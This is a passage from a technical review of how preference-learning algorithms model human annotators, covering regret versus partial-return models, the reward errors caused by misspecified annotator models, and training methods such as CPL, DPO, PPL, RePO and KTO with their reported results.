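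A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could teach people a game in which one roll of a die decides what both actions yield, then change only which payoffs occur on the same roll. Regret theory predicts that this would change the labels, while advantage regret predicts that it wouldn't, because each action's average return stays the same. Both versions would need to display the same number of columns, to avoid the event-splitting effects that misled earlier experimenters. Researchers could also tell only half the participants that they will see what the rejected action would have yielded, which would help show whether any change comes from anticipated regret or just from comparing numbers.

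### Labels without a stable preference

All these models assume that an annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no such preference when they give the ratings that developers use to train language models. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had rated nearly identical material twice. In 136 of those pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

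The researchers examined 44 inconsistent pairs with identical material. They classified 25 of them, or 57%, as "non-attitudes", answers from someone with no real opinion. That percentage covers only the inconsistent pairs, so it doesn't show that most labels are non-attitudes. Another 14 looked like opinions made up on the spot, for instance about whether a neutral answer was balanced or evasive.

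In a second data set, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100, the maximum, in one wording and 0 in another.

The logistic formula can treat some inconsistency as random error around a fixed score, but these errors did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Algorithms that treat inconsistent answers as noise would learn a more permissive standard than the one the consistent annotators applied.

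These were ratings of single items, and comparisons may be more stable, particularly when one option is clearly better. The van experiments also avoided much of the problem by telling people what to value, so they show how people apply a goal they were taught. That may differ from how people judge a chatbot's advice by their own standards.

In the van experiments on training and question wording, each person labelled a pair only once, and regret matched about 70% of the control groups' labels. Some of the other 30% may come from people who judge in another way, and some from people who would have answered differently if asked again. Showing each annotator a few pairs twice would help separate these causes, because no preference model can correctly predict two contradictory answers to the same pair.

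## How a wrong model of the annotator distorts the learned objective

Leaving something about the annotator out of a preference model causes errors in the learned reward. These errors range from almost none to a reward that favors the opposite of what the annotator wanted.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most algorithms assume that annotators judge segments by partial return, although regret predicted people's labels better in the van experiments. In 2023, Knox and colleagues worked out the consequences of making this assumption when it is wrong. Both preference models add up a number over a segment's steps, which is the reward under partial return and the optimal advantage under regret. Fitting finds whichever numbers best explain the labels, so if annotators follow regret, the algorithm learns the optimal advantage and its designers use it as a reward.

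If the learned advantage is exact, an agent that uses it as a reward still behaves optimally. No advantage is above zero, so the agent's total reward is at most zero, and it reaches zero only by taking a best action at every step. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor.

If advantages are used as rewards in the corridor, a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −2, so the agent should still walk to the goal. It may even learn faster, because the advantages differ between the two directions from the first step, while the true reward is −1 in both. In simulations on 100 grid tasks, agents needed less experience when trained on learned advantages than on the true rewards.

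However, a learned advantage can be off by the same constant at every step, a potentially serious error that can't be detected from labels for segments of equal length. Suppose the values learned for the corridor are all 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. A step away and a step back then earn 1 in total, so the agent can earn more by repeating them forever than by reaching the goal. An agent that picks the action with the highest g in each state avoids the problem, because the constant doesn't change the ranking of actions.

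Knox and colleagues call a segment that starts and ends in the same state a loop. If g adds up to a positive total over at least one loop, an agent that treats g as a reward never finishes the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent always finishes, even when it would do better to keep going. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulations on tiny grids, varying the number of labels, the length of the segments and whether the labels contained errors. Treating g as a reward gave different results from picking the action with the highest g in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the highest loop total correctly predicted which method would do better. In the other two, both methods did nearly as well as possible.

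They fix this by treating a finished task as continuing in a state where nothing happens and every step brings zero reward. Some segments then run past the end of the task. Adding a constant to g for ordinary steps no longer raises both segments' totals equally, so the labels provide evidence about the constant. In 30 larger grids, this moved the highest g in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Without segments that ran past the end, treating g as a reward worked poorly.

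Designers could also subtract the highest g in each state from all the g values in that state. In 90 small grids, this removed every difference between the two methods. Knox and colleagues advise against it because annotators might follow partial return, in which case the subtraction could change which policies are optimal. A designer who is confident that annotators follow regret can pick the action with the highest g instead of treating g as a reward.

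With either method, advantages can still mislead an agent once its environment changes. Suppose an agent is four steps from the goal when someone opens a second exit one step behind it. Under the true reward, the agent should turn back, for a return of −1 instead of −4. The old advantages are still −2 for the step back and 0 for each step forward, so the agent ignores the new exit.

### Rewarding good luck

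The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. Suppose the algorithm assumes advantage regret, but annotators prefer the clip that ends better. The agent can choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that has a 75% chance of winning 11 and a 25% chance of losing 60. The gamble's expected value is 0.75 × 11 − 0.25 × 60 = −6.75, so the agent should refuse it.

The gamble ends better than the certain 0 in 75% of the clips, so it wins 75% of the labels. The regret model gives an action one score whether it wins or loses, so the algorithm looks for a gap between the two scores that makes the logistic curve equal 0.75:

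gap = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

The algorithm estimates that the gamble is better than the certain 0 by 1.1, when it is actually worse by 6.75. More labels only make this estimate more precise. The size of the loss doesn't affect the estimate. If the gamble lost only 6, it would be worth +6.75, but the labels would be the same.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result that covers this case. It calls anything that affects the labels but is missing from the learned score "hidden context". Here, the hidden context is luck. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the standard fitting procedure ranks each option by its average chance of winning a comparison, which is essentially the Borda count voting rule. An option that usually wins by a little can therefore outrank one that sometimes wins by a lot.

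In one simulation, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth exactly its number, and any other option was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. Each option's average value was therefore its number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the option with the highest average, 1, equal to an option worth exactly 0.45.

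The same thing happens when the hidden context is the annotator's identity. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out, although mentioning them would help a minority a great deal and barely inconvenience the rest.

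Luck does not distort the ranking if it affects every option in the same way, for instance by adding an independent draw from the same bell curve to each. Otherwise, replacing the logistic formula may not fix the ranking, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm given only comparisons can always rank options by their average value.

Knox and colleagues suggested using the deterministic form of regret for outcome-based labels, so that the algorithm no longer credits the gamble itself with its good outcomes. But as in the safe-or-risky task, error-free labels of this kind don't show which action is better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* proposes collecting two sets of labels, one about outcomes and one about decisions. For a lottery, the outcome labels show that winning is better than losing, and the decision labels show that buying a ticket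 is a mistake. This seems the better remedy if annotators can keep luck out of the decision labels, but the tunnel experiment gives little reason to expect that they can.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. In one version, each option's scores form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

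where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide curve warns designers that something is missing from the data. They can then make the agent cautious by judging each option by one of its lowest plausible scores.

They tried this on a public set of chatbot comparisons, where some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A cautious version of their method did so for 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

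This method would not find the gamble's true average. A bell curve with 75% of its area above zero has a mean above zero, so the gamble would still look good on average. A cautious agent might refuse it because its scores vary widely, but the same agent could also refuse a gamble that loses only 6.

### Exaggerating rare losses

Suppose annotators know the odds and imagine making the choice themselves, as regret theory describes, while the algorithm again assumes advantage regret. A safe action always yields 0. A risky action yields 1 99% of the time and causes an accident 1% of the time. The algorithm isn't given the severity of the accident, so it infers it from how bad the accident can be before annotators switch to the safe action.

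If annotators judge by averages, they switch when the loss from the accident reaches 99, because 0.99 × 1 = 0.01 × 99. If they use the signed square, they switch when the loss reaches about 10, because 0.99 × 1² ≈ 0.01 × 10². An algorithm that assumes they judge by averages therefore estimates the loss as 99 when it is about 10.

The table repeats the calculation for accidents of different probabilities. The last column uses the average exponent that Baillon and colleagues measured in their students.

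| Chance of an accident | Cost the algorithm infers | True cost, signed square | True cost, exponent of 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 | 15.7 |

The rarer the accident, the more the algorithm overestimates its penalty. The agent will then be too cautious in other situations too. For example, it would take a detour with a penalty of 50 to avoid an accident that is certain to happen but has a penalty of only 10.

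The algorithm exaggerates rare gains in the same way. Regret-averse annotators would give up 1 for a 1% chance of coming out about 10 ahead, so the algorithm would infer that this gain is worth 99. An agent trained on such labels could be too cautious about accidents and too willing to gamble on unlikely gains.

An algorithm could avoid these errors by including the regret function ψ in its preference model. This would require knowing what both actions would have yielded in each state of the world, and how steep the annotator's ψ is. The laboratory measurements of individual people were too unreliable to determine that steepness.

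*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tests a less demanding method, which estimates how consistently a person chooses the better option instead of assuming a fixed level. This improved the inferred rewards when the simulated people making comparisons were short-sighted and gave extreme moments too much weight. It would not correct for regret aversion, because changing the consistency makes the logistic curve steeper or flatter but doesn't move the point where the annotator switches to the safe action.

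Modelling a person's actual bias can be worth the effort. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to compare algorithms that knew which bias a person had with algorithms that assumed noisy but otherwise rational choice. The wrong assumption harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid walked to a nearby reward because they could not see a larger one further away. The algorithm that assumed rational choice inferred that the distant reward couldn't be much larger.

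No study described here has shown that annotators are regret-averse, so these figures show what would happen if they were. Outcome-based labels are a more immediate concern, because outcome bias is well documented.

### Cycles and the choice of pairs

Regret-averse annotators can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Take the earlier cycle, in which each gamble paid 0, 10 and 20 in a different order, and subtract 1 from every payoff of A:

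| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 9 | 19 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A is now the worst gamble on average. With the signed square, its comparison with B adds up to −121 − 121 + 361 = 119, so the annotator still prefers A to B. They still prefer B to C and C to A.

Suppose the developers collect labels only for A against B and for B against C, and the annotator chooses the preferred gamble 90% of the time. Fitting scores A about 2.2 (ln 9) above B, and B the same amount above C. The algorithm therefore ranks A first and predicts that the annotator would prefer it to C about 99% of the time, when the annotator actually prefers C.

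The ranking depends entirely on which pair the developers left out. If they had left out A against B, B would come first and A last, and if they had left out B against C, C would come first. Labels for all three pairs would reveal the cycle, but a single score can't represent it. If the annotator picks the favored gamble equally often in each pair, the algorithm gives all three gambles the same score, even though A is worse on average.

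Cycles can have other causes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces them to people attending to different attributes in different comparisons. A group of annotators can produce a cycle even when each person is consistent. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The same paper cites a proof that pairwise labels can't reveal how preferences differ among annotators, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

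*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the single score with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. This model can represent cyclic preferences, but when preferences are cyclic there may be no best response. The method therefore looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is called a Nash equilibrium in game theory, and it may choose its responses at random.

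*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same approach for image generators and writes the game as

J(p₁, p₂) = P(p₁'s output beats p₂'s) − τ × D(p₁, reference) + τ × D(p₂, reference)

p₁ and p₂ are two policies, D measures how far a policy has moved from a reference policy, and τ sets the weight of that distance. One player chooses p₁ to maximize J, and the other chooses p₂ to minimize it. The distance terms keep both policies close to the original generator. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the same reason for treating preferences as a game: the standard formula can represent only transitive preferences.

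If all three preferences in the example are equally strong and τ is zero, the equilibrium is to choose each of A, B and C a third of the time. This is better than always choosing A, and the result no longer depends on which pair the developers left out, because the method needs all three pairs. But the agent still chooses the worst gamble a third of the time, because the method represents regret-averse preferences faithfully without correcting them.

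### Whether a nearly correct model is good enough

These examples involve large mismatches, but a slightly wrong model of people might lead to only a slightly wrong reward. Most of the theory on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from a person's actions instead of their comparisons. It faces the same difficulty, since the algorithm must assume how people's actions depend on what they want.

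Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging one applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any data set and any assumed model, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts, be likely to produce that data, and still have a true reward very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs such a person by making their behaviour differ from the model's predictions at precisely the actions in the data set. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, which seems right.

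The encouraging result requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. Raising the value of chocolate, for example, should never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

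where c measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues tested this on three grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood the physics or were still learning, and the error in the learned reward shrank as the model of the person improved. They also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. Again, a model closer to the players' behaviour produced a more accurate reward.

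Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order only if one can be turned into the other by three kinds of change:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward
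- potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and takes it back when the agent leaves

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use this result to define a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if they rank all policies alike and at most 1. They show that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which means that the two reward functions have almost nothing in common. A slightly wrong model of how the environment works can do the same.

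Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor. Suppose a person discounts by 0.90 per step, and their reward function adds 900 when they enter a certain state and subtracts 1,000 one step later. The later amount is worth 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 on entry, so the two cancel and do not affect the person's behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.91, the later amount is worth 910, so every visit has a net value of −10. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, every visit would have a net value of −10,000, which could outweigh everything else in the reward function.

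Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a completely wrong reward. Someone who barely cares which of two routes a robot takes will choose each about half the time, so a tiny error can reverse the preference that the algorithm infers. Getting a very weak preference wrong does the person little harm, but the distance measure ignores the overall size of the rewards, so it counts weak preferences as heavily as strong ones.

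With unlimited data, an algorithm can assume the wrong level of randomness in a person's choices and still recover a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, as long as the rest of its model of how the person chooses is correct.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and for measuring the distance between reward functions by the numbers in them. Doubling every reward changes those numbers without changing any decision. The two sides seem to disagree mainly because they allow different reward functions. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm had to infer a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the reward function it learned could not contain enormous hidden bonuses. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and suggest that ruling some out might avoid their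 negative results. A large neural network that scores text is probably closer to their case, though training won't necessarily find the worst reward function that fits the data.

The kind of error can matter as much as its size. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a robot that is wrong about which options a person could choose from. For example, a shopper may buy a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to assess a cheaper one, and the robot then learns that they like flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot infers that the person picked the worst option and learns nearly the opposite of what they want. The same kind of error could easily occur with regret, because how much someone regrets a choice depends on which rejected options they have in mind.

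*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) limits the total amount by which labels from several sources can depart from the assumed model. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the learner's cumulative loss that scale the same way with that total, the number of sources and the length of training. These bounds are most useful when departures are occasional. In the example of the gamble that loses 60, the labels are always wrong in the same way, so the total grows as annotators supply more labels.

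### Whether to correct for regret

Even a perfect model of regret-averse choices would not determine how an agent should act on them, because the same formula fits someone who mistakenly gives large gaps too much weight and someone for whom an outcome really is worse when a better one was available. The agent should accept the earlier gamble, which wins 11 or loses 30 and is worth 0.75 on average, in the first case but refuse it in the second.

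Labels alone don't determine which reading is right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a related impossibility result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. An algorithm that learns people's values and biases from the same data, and favours simple explanations, can always choose some badly wrong combination of the two. Designers therefore need a judgement from outside the data about what counts as a mistake. They can do without it if the algorithm only has to imitate people, but not if it has to act on what people value.

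There is a good case for treating regret aversion as a mistake. An annotator usually judges on behalf of others and won't live with the result. An agent also makes many choices, so its good and bad luck tend to cancel out. If it accepts the gamble above 10,000 times and the results are independent, it gains 7,500 on average, and its chance of losing overall is well under one in 10,000. Someone who refuses each gamble to avoid regret would accept all 10,000 as a package, even with the signed square. Labels given one gamble at a time would therefore train the agent to refuse a package that the annotator wants.

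Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion, since apparent regret aversion shrank or disappeared when experimenters displayed the same gambles differently. It is hard to see why an agent should respect a preference that depends on how many columns a table has.

The case for keeping regret in the learned objective is strongest when someone will feel that regret. Suppose an assistant chooses investments for a client who will follow the prices of the ones it rejected. If the client would gladly give up some profit to avoid regret later, an assistant that ignores this preference serves them badly. Loomes and Sugden's defence of regret applies here because the client both makes the trade-off and gives up the profit.

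Apparent regret aversion may also be sensible caution. Annotators may doubt the odds they were given, or suspect that a rare accident can't be undone. The argument from 10,000 gambles also depends on the results being independent, but copies of the same software may all fail at once.

Correcting for regret that annotators don't feel can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose an accident causes a loss of 99 and has a 1% chance of happening, and annotators correctly judge it by averages. An algorithm that assumes they follow the signed square will estimate the loss at only about 10, and an agent trained on that estimate will be careless about rare accidents. Failing to correct for real regret makes the agent waste effort on avoiding them instead. For serious accidents, carelessness is usually much worse than wasted effort, so the burden of proof should fall on those who want to correct.

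Varying the feedback that annotators expect could help developers decide whether to keep the caution. If the caution disappears when annotators choose for someone who will never learn what the rejected option would have paid, it probably came from anticipated regret, and the agent needs it only when the person affected will find out. If it remains, developers could show the annotators the total result of many such choices and ask whether they still want to refuse. Some will probably change their minds. Those who don't may have a reason that the reward function lacks, which developers should look for before they remove the caution.

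## Regret-based training of language models

Annotators who label text usually compare two complete responses to one prompt. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the task then ends. Nothing comes afterwards, so the optimal advantage of a response is its reward minus the value of the prompt:

A*(prompt, response) = r(prompt, response) − V*(prompt)

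Suppose two responses have rewards of 3 and 1, and the best possible response would have 4. Their partial returns are 3 and 1, and their advantages are −1 and −3. The first response leads by 2 either way, so both preference models give it an 88% chance of being preferred. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) shows that V* cancels for any two responses to the same prompt. Researchers therefore can't use such labels to tell which model annotators follow, however many they collect.

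Comparing replies to different prompts could distinguish the partial-return model from the regret model. For example, a perfect reply to an easy question might have a reward of 2, while a mediocre reply to a hard question has a reward of 3 out of a possible 6. The partial-return model predicts that annotators would prefer the mediocre reply, while the regret model predicts that they would prefer the perfect one.

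### Fine-tuning as learning an advantage

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT apply these labels to conversations with many turns, but train the model as if each turn ended the conversation. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero. Knox and colleagues call this an "unexplained decision" if the learned score is a reward, because rewards should be summed over the whole task. They suggest interpreting the score as an optimal advantage instead.

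Suppose a user asks which laptop to buy. If the assistant recommends one immediately, the response is worth 1 now and 2 over the rest of the conversation, for a total of 3. If it first asks about the user's budget, the response is worth 0 now and 5 later, for a total of 5. Annotators who judge by partial return compare only 0 with 1, so an assistant trained on their labels never asks. Annotators who judge by regret favour asking by 2, because the advantage includes the value of later turns. The assistant can then pick the highest-scoring response at every turn without assuming that later turns don't matter.

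The code is the same under both readings, so the success of chatbots is not evidence for either one. The second reading is correct only if annotators look ahead to later turns, and it is not obvious that they do when they see only one response at a time.

It also doesn't make the scores safe to add up over a conversation. Labels that compare responses to the same prompt leave an unknown constant in the scores for each prompt. These constants don't affect which response scores best for a given prompt, but a sum over several turns could favour conversations because they pass through prompts with high constants, much as a constant error can keep the corridor agent walking in loops.

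Language models write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is a different sequence of decisions. Knox and colleagues treat this sequence as a way of finding a good response, since the user reacts only to the finished text. Developers often train the model by scoring every token zero except the last, and a learned advantage can serve as that final score just as well as a reward can.

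### Where the difference returns

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* observes that single-step labels largely remove the differences between preference models. The differences reappear when annotators judge text that leads to further steps.

If reward comes only with the final answer, two half-finished solutions to a maths problem both have a partial return of zero, but their regret can differ. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10, and a mistake in one solution cuts the chance of reaching it from 80% to 10%. The expected return falls from 8 to 1, so the mistake has a regret of 7.

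Two conversations may start from the same prompt and then diverge. Their later turns begin in different states, whose values no longer cancel, and one conversation may leave the user in a better position than the other. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* states that, to its authors' knowledge, developers have not yet widely used such multi-turn comparisons in training.

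Luck also affects outcomes again when agents use tools. Suppose an agent that needs a current price can either answer from memory or query a database, which returns the right price 80% of the time and otherwise fails. A right price is worth 10, a failure 0 and the answer from memory 5. Querying is worth 8 on average, so it has an advantage regret of 0, and answering from memory has a regret of 3. An annotator who follows advantage regret has a 95% chance of preferring the query even when it fails. One who follows change in expected return has a 99% chance of preferring the answer from memory, because the failed query lowered the expected return by 8.

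### Contrastive preference learning

Fitting a reward function with the regret model takes a lot of computation, which Hejna and colleagues avoid by training the policy directly. Their method, contrastive preference learning (CPL), has four steps:

1. Assume that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with weight α. Researchers call this maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.
2. Under this assumption, the optimal policy satisfies π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s,a)/α), so A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s).
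3. In the regret model, replace each advantage with α times the log-probability that the policy in training gives to the action.
4. Adjust the policy until the observed labels are as probable as possible.

With α = 1 and no discounting, a segment's score is the log of the product of its action probabilities. If the policy gives the two actions in one segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two actions in another 0.5 and 0.1, the products are 0.2 and 0.05. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first segment is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 80%. If annotators prefer it more often than that, training makes its actions more likely relative to those in the second segment.

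The advantage in these steps differs slightly from Knox and colleagues' version. A policy that keeps its choices varied gives even the best action a probability below 1, so the advantage of that action is a little below zero. But the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which rules out the constant error that causes loops.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if annotators follow the regret model and supply unlimited labels. With a finite number of labels, many policies fit equally well. Suppose annotators compare only two of three possible actions and prefer each half the time. A policy that chooses each of those two actions 50% of the time fits the labels, but so does one that chooses each 10% of the time and the untested third action 80% of the time. The researchers therefore multiply the rejected segment's score by a number between 0 and 1, which steers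 the policy towards actions in the data.

"Contrastive Preference Learning" tested its method, CPL, on six simulated robot-arm tasks. On five of them, CPL beat methods that use reinforcement learning when each segment appeared in many comparisons. When learning from images, it ran 1.6 times as fast as a method that first learns a reward, with less than a quarter of the parameters. However, a program computed the preference labels from regret, so they matched CPL's assumption that annotators judge segments by regret.

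CPL had mixed results with human labels. It scored 109 on a hopping robot data set, against 89 for the best alternative, but only 48 on a walking robot data set, against 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking robot labels didn't follow regret, because a single person had assigned them using rules planned in advance.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method for training language models, is a special case of CPL. Rafailov and colleagues published it in 2023 and derived it from rewards. DPO compares single responses to the same prompt and scores each by α log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is a reference model, usually the model before this training. The regret model leads to the same formula because V* cancels, so DPO's success is not evidence for either account of annotators. Hejna and colleagues also extend the formula to segments of several steps, and *Offline Safe Policy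 Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on that version.

### Whose later mistakes count

The optimal advantage assumes that the agent acts optimally after each action, although the agent that produced the data may not have. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one state leads to a return of 20 under an optimal policy, while a weaker policy does better in a different state and gets 10. An algorithm that assumes the same optimal policy produced both results can attribute the conflict only to randomness in the environment, and may learn to prefer the wrong state.

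Their method, PPL, records which policy π produced each segment and defines

regret = V*(s) − Q^π(s,a) = −α [log π*(a|s) − D̄(π, π*)]

Here D̄ is the expected total divergence between the two policies' choices at later steps. The formula contains only policies, so again there is no need to learn a reward. In training, the policy being learned replaces π*, and the rest of the segment provides an estimate of D̄. If the source of a segment is unknown, the algorithm assumes it came from a policy that takes the observed actions with probability 1. Without the D̄ term, PPL becomes CPL.

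This definition can count a mistake more than once. Suppose an agent's policy in the corridor always makes three correct moves and then a wrong one that reduces its total reward by 2. Ignoring the bonus for variety, each of the four moves has a regret of 2, for a total of 8, though the agent lost only 2. In practice, PPL averages over later steps instead of summing them, which reduces the repeated counting.

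Cho and colleagues compared the methods on six robot-arm tasks with four data sets each. PPL had a higher success rate than CPL in 22 of the 24 cases. When picking objects from a bin, with mixed data and few comparisons, PPL succeeded 84% of the time and CPL 18%. PPL outperformed the method that learns a reward first in only 14 cases, though it used about 6% as many parameters. The results support recording the source of the data, but they are not evidence about how people judge, because a program again supplied the labels from estimated regret.

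### RePO

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* adapts PPL to text under the name regret-based preference optimization (RePO). Write q for the text so far, o for the next token, and μ for the model that wrote the response. Then

regret = V*(q) − Q^μ(q,o) = −α [log(π*(o|q) / π_ref(o|q)) − D̄(μ, π*)]

The logarithm is DPO's score for a single token. The new term, D̄, measures how far the writer's later choices diverge from those of the optimal policy. RePO estimates D̄ by averaging log(μ/π) over the remaining tokens, where μ is the writer's probability for each token and π is that of the model in training. A variant, RePO_det, sets μ to 1 for text from an unknown model.

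Suppose the optimal policy gives a token a probability of 0.4, the reference model gives it 0.2, and D̄ is 0.3. With α = 1, the regret is −(0.69 − 0.3) = −0.39. Under Knox and colleagues' definition, regret is never negative, and their proof of identifiability depends on this. Regret can be negative here because V* includes a penalty for diverging from the reference model, so a good token can be worth more than V*.

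The researchers trained two small Qwen models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For general chat, four other Qwen models answered about 16,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers. For maths, a program checked whether solutions were correct. For the larger model, the table compares RePO with DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), a method inspired by prospect theory. Arena-Hard is a chat test with an AI judge, and the other rows are maths tests.

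| Test | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| MATH | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% |
| MATH500 | 57.8% | 67.6% | 66.2% |
| AMC23 | 35.0% | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| Minerva | 27.2% | 25.7% | 22.4% |

KTO beat RePO on every test in the table, and RePO_det beat KTO only on GSM8K, by 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval 2, another chat test, RePO had a higher raw win rate than KTO with both models (43.7% against 38.9% with the smaller one). With the smaller model, RePO also beat KTO on four of five maths tests, but KTO was slightly ahead on three when the researchers sampled answers with five random seeds.

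RePO's advantage over DPO in maths is also hard to interpret, because the researchers tuned the training settings only for RePO and its variant. Both ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. RePO's large lead over DPO in the chat experiments is better evidence, because all methods had the same learning rate.

Another experiment tested whether RePO already favours complete reasoning. The researchers cut the end off correct solutions and added about 30,000 pairs in which the complete solution was preferred to the cut one. With these pairs, DPO's score on GSM8K rose from 72.6% to 77.7% on the smaller model, while RePO's stayed near 80%. But in the main results DPO scored 77.3% without the extra pairs, so much of its gain may come from differences between training runs.

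### The argument from psychology

Cho and colleagues introduced their definition of regret partly to stop algorithms from mistaking a weak policy for bad luck. That reason matters little for text, where the next state is just the old text plus a new token. The RePO paper acknowledges this and offers a psychological reason instead. Citing Kahneman and Miller and Ruth Byrne on counterfactual thinking, it argues that people judge partial reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead.

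The first half of the argument is plausible because people in the van experiments cared where a segment led. But this supports Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return just as well.

The second half does not lead to RePO's formula. Research on counterfactual thinking concerns how people compare what happened with specific alternatives, whereas RePO's regret is a gap between two expected values. It has no regret function ψ and doesn't include what a rejected response would have led to in the same circumstances. The formula also depends on how probable each token was under the model that wrote the text, which an annotator can't see. This dependence may be useful as a correction for data from different models, but it is hard to believe as a description of someone's judgement.

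The experiments could not have tested the psychology of regret, because no person supplied a label. The maths labels depended only on whether the final answer was correct, not on imagined alternatives. The paper takes RePO's maths results as a sign that regret is useful beyond human feedback, but they fit at least as well with the view that regret's benefits have little to do with how humans give feedback.

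### Gains, losses and a reference point

KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, borrows a formula from the psychology of choice more directly. It needs only a verdict of good or bad on each response, not a comparison. If a response's score is α log(π/π_ref), as in DPO, training tries to increase these values:

value of a good response = λ_w × σ(score − z)

value of a bad response = λ_l × σ(z − score)

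σ is the logistic S-curve, and z is a reference point that separates gains from losses. The curve flattens in both directions, so moving a score further from z matters less and less, as in prospect theory. Setting λ_l above λ_w gives bad responses more weight, which is how the method can express loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains. In the comparison with RePO both weights were 1, so KTO's good results there owe nothing to loss aversion.

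KTO's reference point, z, resembles the expectation in Bell's theory of disappointment. It is the average divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which equals the average score of the trained model's own responses. A response counts as a gain or a loss relative to what the model usually produces. The resemblance is only formal, because z describes the model and not what any user or annotator expected. KTO's formula also has no rejected response, so it has no counterpart to regret.

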